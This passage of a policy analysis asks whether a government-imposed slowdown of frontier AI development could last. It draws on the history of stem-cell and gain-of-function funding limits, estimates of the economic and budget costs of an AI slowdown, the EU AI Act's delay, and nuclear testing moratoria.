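In July 2006 Congress passed a bill to fund research on lines from surplus embryos at fertility clinics, regardless of when scientists had extracted them. Bush vetoed it, the first veto of his presidency. The House voted 235 to 193 to override him, well short of the two-thirds required. He vetoed a similar bill in June 2007. Clinton had faced a comparable House majority on encryption and conceded before the bill reached him, but his administration was already divided over whether the controls were worth keeping. Bush believed in his rule, and a president can keep a restriction that most of both chambers oppose if just over a third of one chamber votes to sustain his veto.

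Meanwhile, scientists were learning to make similar cells without embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto inserted four genes into mouse skin cells, which turned them into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 his team and Thomson's separately did the same with human cells. Researchers call these induced pluripotent stem cells, where "pluripotent" means able to become any type of cell in the body. The early methods left foreign genes in the cells, which raised a risk of cancer. Still, scientists could now use ordinary federal grants to study many of the same questions with cells made from skin.

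A substitute reduces the losses from restraint because it supplies much of what the restricted activity would have. In the inequality, it lowers I, which here includes lost research as well as lost income. Induced cells improved with time, whereas existing AI models would be only a partial substitute during a slowdown and would lose value as foreign models overtook them.

### Why the rule ended in 2009

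President Obama signed an order lifting the restriction on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office. Economic pressure does not explain the timing well, because the restriction was lifted when it was doing the least harm. The losses to American science had been greatest around 2003. By 2009 states were paying for the research, American laboratories led the world in it, and induced stem cells had made embryos less necessary.

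A change of president explains the timing much better. Bush saw a large moral benefit in the rule and Obama did not, so B, the perceived benefit, fell sharply in January 2009 without any new evidence about stem cells. The rule was also easy to reverse, because it was an executive policy that Obama could end with a signature. His party may have mattered less, since John McCain, the Republican he defeated, had voted for the 2006 bill to loosen the limits.

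Economic motives played a bigger role in building the coalition against the rule. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* lists economic growth and national pride among the rewards of the field. It also emphasizes patients waiting for cures, and it is unknown how many Proposition 71 voters cared more about jobs than about treating diseases such as diabetes. In 2020, long after federal money had returned, 51 percent of California voters approved another $5.5 billion in bonds for the state funder created in response to the restriction.

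Federal rules on fetal tissue, which researchers obtain after abortions, have also depended on who is president. The first Trump administration stopped its use on the NIH's own campus and made outside grants harder to get, and the Biden administration lifted those restrictions. In January 2026 the second Trump administration imposed a stricter rule on all NIH-funded research, the Associated Press reported. Only 77 projects used the tissue in 2024, too few for lost business to explain these changes.

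### Limits that lasted or changed by small steps

Obama's order left the Dickey-Wicker amendment in place, so the NIH still cannot pay anyone to extract stem cells from embryos. The amendment is a rider, a policy condition attached to an annual spending bill, and it expires with the bill. Congress has renewed it every year since the 1990s. Both chambers kept it in their bills for fiscal 2026, according to ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a summary by the Southern Baptists' public policy arm, which supports the amendment.

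The federal assault weapons ban lapsed because renewing it would have required a separate law. This rider also has an expiry date, but it is renewed as part of what is typically the largest bill for domestic programmes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* explains. Lawmakers who want to remove it must put funding for hospitals and schools at risk. The rider is also easy to tolerate, because a private laboratory can extract a stem cell line and federally funded scientists can then study it. That reading of the law survived a court challenge that briefly halted federal funding in 2010.

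Germany's 2002 law applied to private researchers as well as public ones. It let them import embryonic stem cells only if laboratories abroad had extracted the cells before 1 January 2002, so that German demand could not cause the destruction of further embryos. As in the United States, the permitted lines aged. In 2008 parliament moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 but kept the principle, which gave researchers newer cells without giving opponents a reason to reopen the whole law. Such a concession can relieve pressure for years, but the restriction still held back German research. German scientists contributed to 4 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, against 7 percent of those on RNA interference, though some of that gap may reflect German attitudes to embryo research.

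In October 2014, the US government also paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more transmissible in mammals. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and avian flu before the pause, according to Steenhuysen's *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (2017). The pause ended in December 2017, after officials had reviewed the risks and benefits and set up a panel to examine such proposals before funding them, according to the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

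The U.S. pause on funding high-risk virus research is weak evidence about how a pause withstands pressure. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said that the agency had kept funding some of these experiments during the pause and that the new policy was not a significant shift, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Few people lost much by waiting. The pause does show that a temporary limit can end in an orderly way if the government ties it to a task, in this case a review, though the review took more than three years.

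### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the NIH stopped accepting new embryonic stem cell lines while it assessed whether science still needs them. Scientists with federal grants can keep using the 503 lines approved since 2009, so the pause resembles Bush's rule with a much longer list. NIH (2026) justified the pause by pointing to induced cells as a substitute. Its spending on induced cells keeps rising, while its spending on embryonic cells has levelled off since 2019, and it last approved a new embryonic line in December 2023. In April the International Society for Stem Cell Research asked the agency to lift the pause, arguing that embryonic cells remain essential, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*.

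Gain-of-function rules have become much stricter since the Covid-19 pandemic, which the Trump administration blames on a laboratory leak. In May 2025, Trump suspended federal funding for the most dangerous work. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, turned the suspension into a ban. The ban covers experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review borderline projects, with a faster process for emergencies and national security. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported microbiologists' objections that the definitions are too broad and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

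The new policy goes further than Bush's rule in dealing with rival funders. Universities that take federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous gain-of-function work funded by others and report it to their main federal funder every year. Institutions without federal money are only warned that they may become ineligible for future grants and contracts if they ignore the standards. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work altogether would take a new statute. Because universities depend on federal grants, the reporting duty gives the government a good view of their work. AI companies depend far less on those grants, so a government that wanted to slow their work would need such a statute from the start.

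## What a slowdown would do to growth, markets and public budgets

Bush's stem cell rule lasted almost eight years partly because little money depended on it. Far more money depends on frontier AI. Americans spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or about 2.5 percent of the economy, a larger share than the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s reached. A slowdown would put some of this spending at risk and so raise I, the lost income in the inequality.

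A slowdown could hurt the economy in four ways. Companies would build less. Share prices would fall, and households that own shares would spend less. Some firms that borrowed to build data centres might default, and governments would collect less tax. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argues that people who credit AI with keeping the country out of recession must mean the first two, investment and household spending. Economists have measured both and found modest effects. The effects on debt and tax receipts are harder to measure and are probably a greater threat to a slowdown.

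### Investment and imports

The claim that AI supplies about half of American growth began with a calculation by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama. Fortune (2025) reported that he took spending on data centres and information technology out of the figures for the first half of 2025 and found that GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent without it. In a later interview, Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, he attributed "roughly half" of growth to the data-centre boom.

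In November 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimated a much smaller effect. The buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying rise in share prices. Imports are the main reason for the gap between Furman's estimates.

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending and subtracting imports:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

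Here C is household consumption, I is investment (not the lost income above), G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. If an American company imports $1 million worth of servers, I and M both rise by $1 million and GDP stays the same. Removing the servers from I but not from M then makes GDP look $1 million smaller than it would have been without the purchase. Michael Waugh, a Federal Reserve economist, found that imports of AI-related products had grown 73 percent since 2023 and all other imports 3 percent, according to Fortune (2026). The subtraction also looks larger when growth is weak, as it was in early 2025, because the same amount is a larger share of total growth.

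For the newer estimate, Furman used FRB/US, the 284-equation model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff have used for forecasting since 1996. The only shock he applied was spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction above its 2015–2022 trend. The extra spending starts in mid-2024 and reaches 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75 percent of it went on imports, based on import shares of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction.

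A quarter of 1.3 percent is about 0.3 percent, which matches the model's figure for GDP. Builders and suppliers add to demand by spending their extra earnings, but the Fed in the model raises interest rates in response, which discourages house building. The two effects roughly cancel. Unemployment is about 0.1 percentage point lower than it would have been, or 0.3 points lower with the stock boom included.

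The model is close to symmetric, so Furman could also use it to estimate the effect of a reversal. If the building boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Half a point is roughly $170 billion, a painful loss but well short of a recession. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reports a similar result from Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, who used a different method. She estimated that rising AI investment had added 0.3 points to growth the previous year, that growth would lose this contribution if investment levelled off, and that a 10 percent cut in spending might take a further 0.1 percent off GDP. Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the hardware, would lose several times as much.

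Furman's reversal is harsher than many slowdowns would be, since it wipes out all the spending above trend. A law that limited training but let companies keep running finished models would preserve much of the demand for data centres. But his estimate is too mild in other ways. Nobody in his simulation panics, because people form expectations from past patterns in the data. He also leaves out any productivity gain from AI, which could be the largest loss. Redwood expects AI to raise American productivity by about 1 percent a year for several years. Delaying that entire gain by a year would cost about $340 billion in output a year until the country caught up. The true figure would be lower because companies would still be adopting the models they already had, but nobody has a good estimate of how much lower.

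Voters would hardly notice the growth lost to a slowdown, just as they would hardly notice any disaster it prevented, so the lost growth is unlikely to produce a campaign for repeal. Falling share prices would be much more visible.

### Share prices and household spending

Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, by Furman's count. When shares rise, their owners feel richer and spend part of the gain, and when shares fall they cut back, a pattern economists call the wealth effect. Americans are unusually exposed to it. Shares made up nearly 40 percent of gross household wealth in the United States in 2025, against 15 percent in France, according to *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* by Bigot and Espic (2026), two economists at France's central bank.

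Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, worked through the case of a $3 trillion fall in share values in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). He took from Bigot and Espic's work an estimate that households spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth. The loss of spending is then

$3,000 billion × 0.027 = $81 billion a year.

That is about 0.24 percent of GDP, or a third of a percent of household consumption. Consumption had grown 2.5 percent in the year to September 2026, so the loss would cut its growth to a little under 2.2 percent. Chinn concluded that the fall would not push GDP growth below zero by itself, but added that disorder in financial markets could do further damage by making people uncertain.

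At the same rate, a $10 trillion fall would cost $270 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP, which could tip a country that was already growing slowly into recession. The 2.7 cents is also uncertain, and estimates of how much rising wealth adds to the economy vary. Using a model fitted to data from 1990 to 2019, Bigot and Espic found that rising wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1 percent growth in American consumption in 2025. This is about 0.7 points of GDP growth, since consumption is nearly 70 percent of GDP. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, estimated the same effect at 0.1 points. Redwood's figure for the past year's rally is 0.4 percent of GDP, and Furman's simulation implies about 0.3 percent for the AI stock boom.

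One reason the estimates differ is that rich households own most of the shares and change their spending less when their wealth changes. A later post, *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman 2026), summarizes Furman's own work on the question. Households did not raise their spending much as the market climbed, he argues, so they would not need to cut back drastically if it fell. If he is right, the people who would lose the most money in a slowdown are those best able to bear it, and they are also the people senators and presidents hear from most.

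### What traders did on 14 September

Investors have had to guess once what a slowdown would do to AI companies. On the Monday after Amodei's first essay, chipmakers fell. Nvidia lost more than 3 percent, Intel, AMD and Marvell lost between 5 and 6 percent, and an index of semiconductor companies fell almost 6 percent. But Alphabet rose almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Amazon fell 1.6 percent. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, was down 147 points (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026), or less than 1 percent.

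Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Nvidia earns its money when others build data centres. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for that building, and if progress slowed they could stop and collect the returns on what they already own. Amazon did this with warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow surged. The saving would be large. In October, The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more on new assets than their businesses brought in.

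A slowdown would therefore move income from the companies that sell AI equipment to some of those that buy it. Unlike the encryption controls, a limit on AI could give several of the richest technology companies a short-term reason to tolerate it, as long as it bound all of them equally.

One morning of trading is weak evidence of how much anyone would lose. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds had reached 5 percent, and traders were expecting the Fed to raise rates that week. Any of these could push technology shares down. Roytburg also wrote before noon, so her figures were not closing prices.

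Even if AI had been the only news, the fall in chip shares wouldn't show how large a loss traders expected from a slowdown. A share price moves by roughly the change in the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. If the slowdown news caused the whole 6 percent fall and made traders think a lasting slowdown 10 percentage points more likely, they expected such a slowdown to cost chipmakers 60 percent of their value. If it raised the probability by 30 points, they expected a loss of 20 percent. Nobody recorded how much the probability changed. Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no laboratory had announced a halt to training, and Trump dismissed the idea the same day. The split in share prices between companies that buy chips and those that sell them is more reliable evidence than the size of the fall, because higher oil prices and interest rates don't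 obviously favour Meta over Nvidia.

### Data-centre debt

Until recently the largest technology companies paid for construction out of their own profits. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Michelle Bowman said in November that AI-linked borrowing would probably exceed $800 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). That is close to the annual cost of the American AI buildout, though some of the borrowing presumably pays for other things.

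Much of the exposure does not appear as debt. A separate company can borrow the money, build a data centre and lease it to an AI company for fifteen or twenty years. The AI company has promised the rent, but it need not record the lease as a liability before the lease begins. Fed Governor Michael Barr put AI companies' off-balance-sheet obligations at more than $3 trillion, said they had grown faster than recorded debt, and warned that investors may struggle to work out who would bear the losses (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). The Wharton finance professor Joao Gomes had made a similar complaint in August in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026).

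A slowdown would strain these arrangements because rent and interest fall due whether or not a new model is ready. The chips that secure some of the loans also lose value within a few years. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay rent on half-used buildings for a long time, but a younger company that rents out chips, or a laboratory that depends on new investment every year, could not. Losses on shares grow in proportion to the fall in price, whereas debt can look safe for months and then fail suddenly, when one large tenant stops paying and its lenders discover how much they have lent to similar companies.

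Furman thinks that if the AI boom hides a big problem, it is probably here. Yet he doubts that a bust would turn into another 2008, because nearly everyone is already worried. The dangerous loans of 2008 were those that lenders had thought completely safe, and nervous lenders ask for better terms and keep more in reserve. This argument rests on one crisis, and few lenders have priced a government-ordered slowdown into their loans. They could do so if they knew the terms in advance. A limit announced a year ahead would give them time to stop making the riskiest loans, whereas one imposed overnight after an accident would leave them holding the loans they had already made.

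### Tax receipts

AI share prices quickly affect California's budget because the state's income tax falls heavily on high earners, who receive much of their income as stock pay and investment gains. Shares in the largest Nasdaq companies have risen more than 150 percent since late 2022, and the state's income tax receipts grew at twice their usual rate over the last three fiscal years, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) by the nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office. Even with this extra revenue, the office forecasts a $2 billion deficit at the end of 2027–28 and much larger ones afterwards.

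The analysts also modelled a stock market that peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027, which would push annual deficits above $30 billion. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, puts the deficit at $35 billion by 2028–29, about one-seventh of the state's general fund revenue in 2025–26. Reserves would not cover a gap that large. Without a crash, the office expects a $15 billion gap that year. Closing even that would mean undoing essentially every expansion of state services since 2019–20, or passing a new tax bigger than the existing surcharge on top earners.

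Forecasts of this kind often miss, but California has been through a milder version of such a shortfall. After the market fell in 2022, income tax receipts over two years were $65 billion below the budgeted amount, according to the same office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). The office thought a repeat of the dot-com crash could leave a $100 billion shortfall.

The crash the office describes is unrelated to regulation; its analysts believe the boom is probably a speculative bubble that could burst on its own. If the crash comes first, much of the income a slowdown would have cost will already be gone, so the added cost of a limit will be low. But if a slowdown takes effect a few months before a crash that was coming anyway, opponents will blame it for the crash, and nobody will be able to prove them wrong.

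The federal government also depends on tax from these capital gains, but it can borrow to cover a shortfall, while California's constitution requires a balanced budget. According to the Treasury, taxpayers owed about $127 billion in federal capital gains tax for 2000 and about $49 billion for 2002, although the top rate on long-term gains stayed at 20 percent. The $78 billion drop was about 4 percent of federal revenue at the time.

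A slowdown might raise corporate tax receipts for a while. Federal law since 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they install it, so a company that stops buying servers has fewer deductions and a larger taxable profit. The larger risk to the federal budget is weaker productivity growth, which would take longer to have an effect. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than expected, deficits would grow by roughly $300 billion over a decade.

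People who own no shares in their own name can still lose money through their pensions. Redwood expects the market to be 17 percent below its October peak by the end of 2027. With a fall of that size, someone with $200,000 in a retirement account, 60 percent of it in American shares, would lose about $20,000. State and city workers usually have a guaranteed pension instead, so if the fund's investments fall short, their employer has to contribute more, generally over many years. A state such as California would then face higher pension contributions on top of lower tax receipts, because both depend on the same shares.

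The pressure would be strongest in state capitals. Governors could not repeal a federal slowdown, but they could lobby for repeal. California has the largest delegation in the House, and its members would hear about closed clinics well before they heard about any danger the slowdown had averted.

### States and the data centres themselves

Data centres also affect state and county budgets. More than thirty states waive sales tax on servers to attract them, so a state loses less direct revenue when one is not built than the size of the investment suggests. Counties often do better because they tax the property. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) found lasting local gains in employment and the number of businesses, along with higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices. A slowdown would leave existing buildings on the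 tax rolls, but counties that also tax the equipment would collect less as the chips aged and were not replaced.

For years this competition meant that one state's restriction had little effect. If New York refused a data centre, Texas took it, and AI companies lost little because users don't care where the machines are. In July 2026 New York put a moratorium on data-centre construction. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* reports that Texas then paused construction too. In an August 2025 survey, 43 percent of Americans said they would support a data centre near them and 42 percent were opposed. About a year later, support had fallen to 21 percent and opposition had risen to 71 percent.

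Most of the objections concern electricity, water and household bills rather than the risks of advanced AI. A moratorium on construction is a poor substitute for limiting frontier development, since laboratories can keep training in existing buildings. Still, it is a rare case of two large states accepting a visible loss of investment. Politicians who fear local voters more than lost growth may not rush to end a slowdown just because it stops construction.

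### The argument that AI is too big to slow

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, favours long-run limits on data centres to stop AI from outbidding people for energy. But he warned that widespread bans now would cut off the main source of American growth, put many people out of work and damage retirement savings. Many people who favour a slowdown share this fear. A reader asked the columnist Matthew Yglesias whether bursting the AI bubble would crash the economy and so force politicians to continue the AI race.

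Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the fear assumes the rest of the economy would not adjust. He argued that the workers, electricity and credit now going to data centres would find other uses. Furman's figures give this some support. Private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, factory construction fell 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13 percent. If AI crowded out some of that building by driving up interest rates and wages, a slowdown would let part of it return. But some of the decline surely has other causes, such as the difficulty of filling offices since the pandemic.

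The effect of a slowdown would also depend on the state of the economy when it began. Furman describes an economy that the Fed considers to be at full employment, with inflation above its target. In such an economy the Fed can respond to a fall in AI spending by cutting interest rates, and might welcome the chance. It would have much less room to cut in a weak economy with rates already low. Even under good conditions the adjustment takes a year or more. An electrician who wires data centres in rural Virginia cannot immediately start work on an apartment block in Ohio, and a chip designer may never find comparable work.

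Smith's critics have the stronger argument on growth. Furman, Redwood and Chinn, using different methods, all expect a reversal to slow the economy without causing a recession. His warning about retirement savings is harder to answer. The losses would be large, quick and easy to attribute to the slowdown, and a president who watches the stock market would see them every day. Economists can show that the country would recover, but the political pressure depends on how much the president and Congress mind the losses before then.

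### Europe's delay of its AI Act

The European Union has already loosened its AI rules to help growth, before any crash. Its AI Act set strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed to the delay in 2026.

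The companies had not shown that these duties, which were not yet in force, were losing them money. Expected losses were enough, as Kydland and Prescott would have predicted of a promise that had yet to be carried out. The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and enforcing rules that nobody knew how to follow would have been hard to defend. It is difficult to say how much of the delay was due to worries about growth and how much to the late standards.

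The EU delayed its high-risk rules but kept the ones closest to a slowdown, which since August 2025 have required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Those duties cover a handful of mostly American companies, while the high-risk rules would have reached thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, which expected to bear the cost. An American slowdown would fall on American firms, so Washington would face the kind of pressure that led Brussels to delay the high-risk rules.

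## Why some weapons moratoria broke and others held

The EU loosened its AI rules because companies expected them to cost money, and military rivalry played little part. The main argument for ending a weapons restriction is a rival's strength, so weapons moratoria are the best guide to S, the security loss in the inequality. The United States has stopped testing nuclear weapons twice. The first halt lasted 34 months before the Soviet Union broke it, and the second has lasted since 1992. In 2025, five European countries gave notice that they would leave a landmine ban that each had accepted for more than a decade.

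### The unwritten moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests alarmed people around the world in the 1950s. President Eisenhower told his advisers in 1954 that other countries saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, opposed a halt to testing, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule it until 1958, when his science advisers made a case for a ban.

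The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing consisted of separate announcements. On 31 March, days after finishing its largest test series yet, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. That summer, experts met in Geneva and concluded that a network of instruments could detect tests. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year once treaty talks began, as long as the Soviet Union did not test. The talks opened on 31 October. Government histories collected by ICAAD, an advocacy group that archives documents on testing in the Marshall Islands, call the arrangement "unpoliced", since no treaty defined it and no inspectors checked compliance.

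The Soviet Union went on testing for a few days after the talks opened. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower protested but kept the American halt in place for the time being. Both sides also kept some leeway during the halt. In 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran a few dozen experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, to check that a warhead would not explode in an accident.

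Confidence in detection soon fell. TIME reported that American scientists had reworked the data from an underground explosion of October 1958 and found that seismographs could not reliably identify underground tests below 20 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. It also reported that the testing halt had delayed a smaller warhead for the next version of the Minuteman missile.

In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, issued on 29 December 1959, Eisenhower (1959) let the American commitment lapse. He considered the country "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance, and said that weapons research in the laboratories would continue. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless the Western powers did.

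France had not promised to stop testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Moscow argued that an American ally was testing on NATO's behalf. This was probably more of a pretext than a reason, because the Soviet Union resumed testing four months after the last of these French tests, and a crisis had broken out over Berlin in the meantime.

In June 1961 Khrushchev pressed the Western powers to give up their position in West Berlin. Kennedy responded in July with a larger defence budget and a call-up of reserves, and East Germany began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August. Khrushchev had already told his weapons scientists on 10 July to prepare for nuclear tests. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that he passed Khrushchev a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans, and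 that Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests. The Soviet government announced on 31 August that it would resume testing, and did so the next day. The White House (1961) called the announcement "atomic blackmail".

A week later US intelligence agencies explained the Soviet decision to resume testing in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). They thought technical and military needs had become increasingly important to the Soviets, and that Moscow had lost interest in a treaty by early spring. The Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) lists missile defence as probably the most urgent need. The text released by the CIA (1961) adds that Khrushchev had hoped his threats over Berlin would win concessions, but the West had responded with military preparations. The agencies were guessing about a closed government,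 but Sakharov's dates support them on one point, since Khrushchev had decided to test at least seven weeks before he said so, while his diplomats were still attending the talks in Geneva.

### What the unprepared side lost

The Soviet Union set off more than fifty nuclear explosions in about two months, including the largest ever, at 50 megatons. The United States had announced ten Soviet tests, three of them in the megaton range, by the time it responded on 15 September with a small underground test in Nevada. Kennedy complained that the Soviets had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation".

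When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States could respond quickly only with low-yield tests. The Nevada site was ready, but fallout ruled out large explosions there, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Larger tests had to be held in the Pacific, which required ships, aircraft and instruments that took months to assemble. The Pacific series, called Dominic, began in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet tests resumed. In the meantime, Soviet scientists gathered data on high-yield weapons and missile defence that American scientists could not.

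The Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961 did limited military damage. The United States had far more warheads, Kennedy had declared the stockpile sufficient that August, and the Soviet 50-megaton bomb was too heavy to be of much use. But the Soviet tests made the United States less willing to try another moratorium. In a televised address in March 1962, Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He said the government had considered keeping the laboratories on standby in case the other side resumed testing, but had found it impossible because leading scientists in a free society won't spend years preparing an experiment that may never happen.

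### The treaty of 1963

Negotiators had disagreed over how to verify a ban on underground tests. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments wanted an agreement, and they reached one by leaving out underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect an explosion with its own equipment. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after the administration had promised to keep the country ready to resume the banned tests.

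The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but it barely constrained the weapons programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 tests after signing. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Neither superpower used the French and Chinese tests as a reason to leave, because both could easily ignore them while they remained free to develop whatever weapons they wanted.

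### The American moratorium since 1992

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. That autumn Congress passed a temporary ban on underground tests in an annual spending bill. President George H. W. Bush opposed the ban but signed the bill, which also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. The clause that matters most now, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), bars American tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the prohibition ends.

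India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and North Korea has tested six times since 2006. The escape clause in the US testing moratorium took effect more than twenty years ago, so the halt has since been a voluntary policy that any president could drop. In 1999 the Senate also rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, by 51 votes to 48, and the treaty has never come into force. Presidents of both parties have kept the moratorium anyway.

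One reason the US moratorium on nuclear testing has held is the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which President Clinton set up in 1993 to keep warheads reliable without exploding them. Each year, scientists take sample warheads apart and check for aging parts. In subcritical experiments, they use conventional explosives to compress plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The government had run 34 of these experiments by May 2024. Supercomputers simulate a full explosion, and scientists check the simulations against records from past nuclear tests. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces report on whether the weapons still work.

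The programme replaced much of what the laboratories had lost. The commission that ran them in the 1950s had been the strongest opponent of a halt, but after 1993 a halt brought them money for new machines and interesting physics. For fiscal 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the warheads, requested $4.2 billion for the research side alone, $1.1 billion more than the year before. Support was still incomplete in 1999, when the programme was young and the laboratory directors could not assure the Senate that it would succeed, which hurt the treaty's chances.

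The United States also stopped while it was ahead. According to *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, it had carried out 1,054 tests, against 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China, and had learned more from each one. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that if everyone started testing again, Russia and China would have the most to learn. On this view the halt makes the United States more secure, so S is negative. It also helped that the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991 and Russia had already stopped testing, so the United States had no dangerous rival in the moratorium's first years.

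### Trump's order to resume testing

At the end of October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump posted that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would run any such test, soon said the tests would be "noncritical explosions", which test the other parts of a weapon without setting off a nuclear explosion (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). Brandon Williams, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, had told senators earlier that year that he would not advise explosive testing. But a White House official said that nothing had been ruled out, according to a report reposted by the University of Arizona. President Putin had already said that Russia would respond in kind to anyone's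 tests.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields of several hundred tons of TNT. He said China had muffled its tests by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

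China called the U.S. accusation that it had tested a nuclear weapon a pretext for American tests. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that outside experts could not settle the matter. The test ban treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small tremors on the day of the alleged test, twelve seconds apart, but it can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tons or more, compared with 20 kilotons in the late 1950s. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test could look like one of 8 to 15 tons. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found one signal that was consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake. Inspectors could examine the site if the treaty were in force, but it isn't, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

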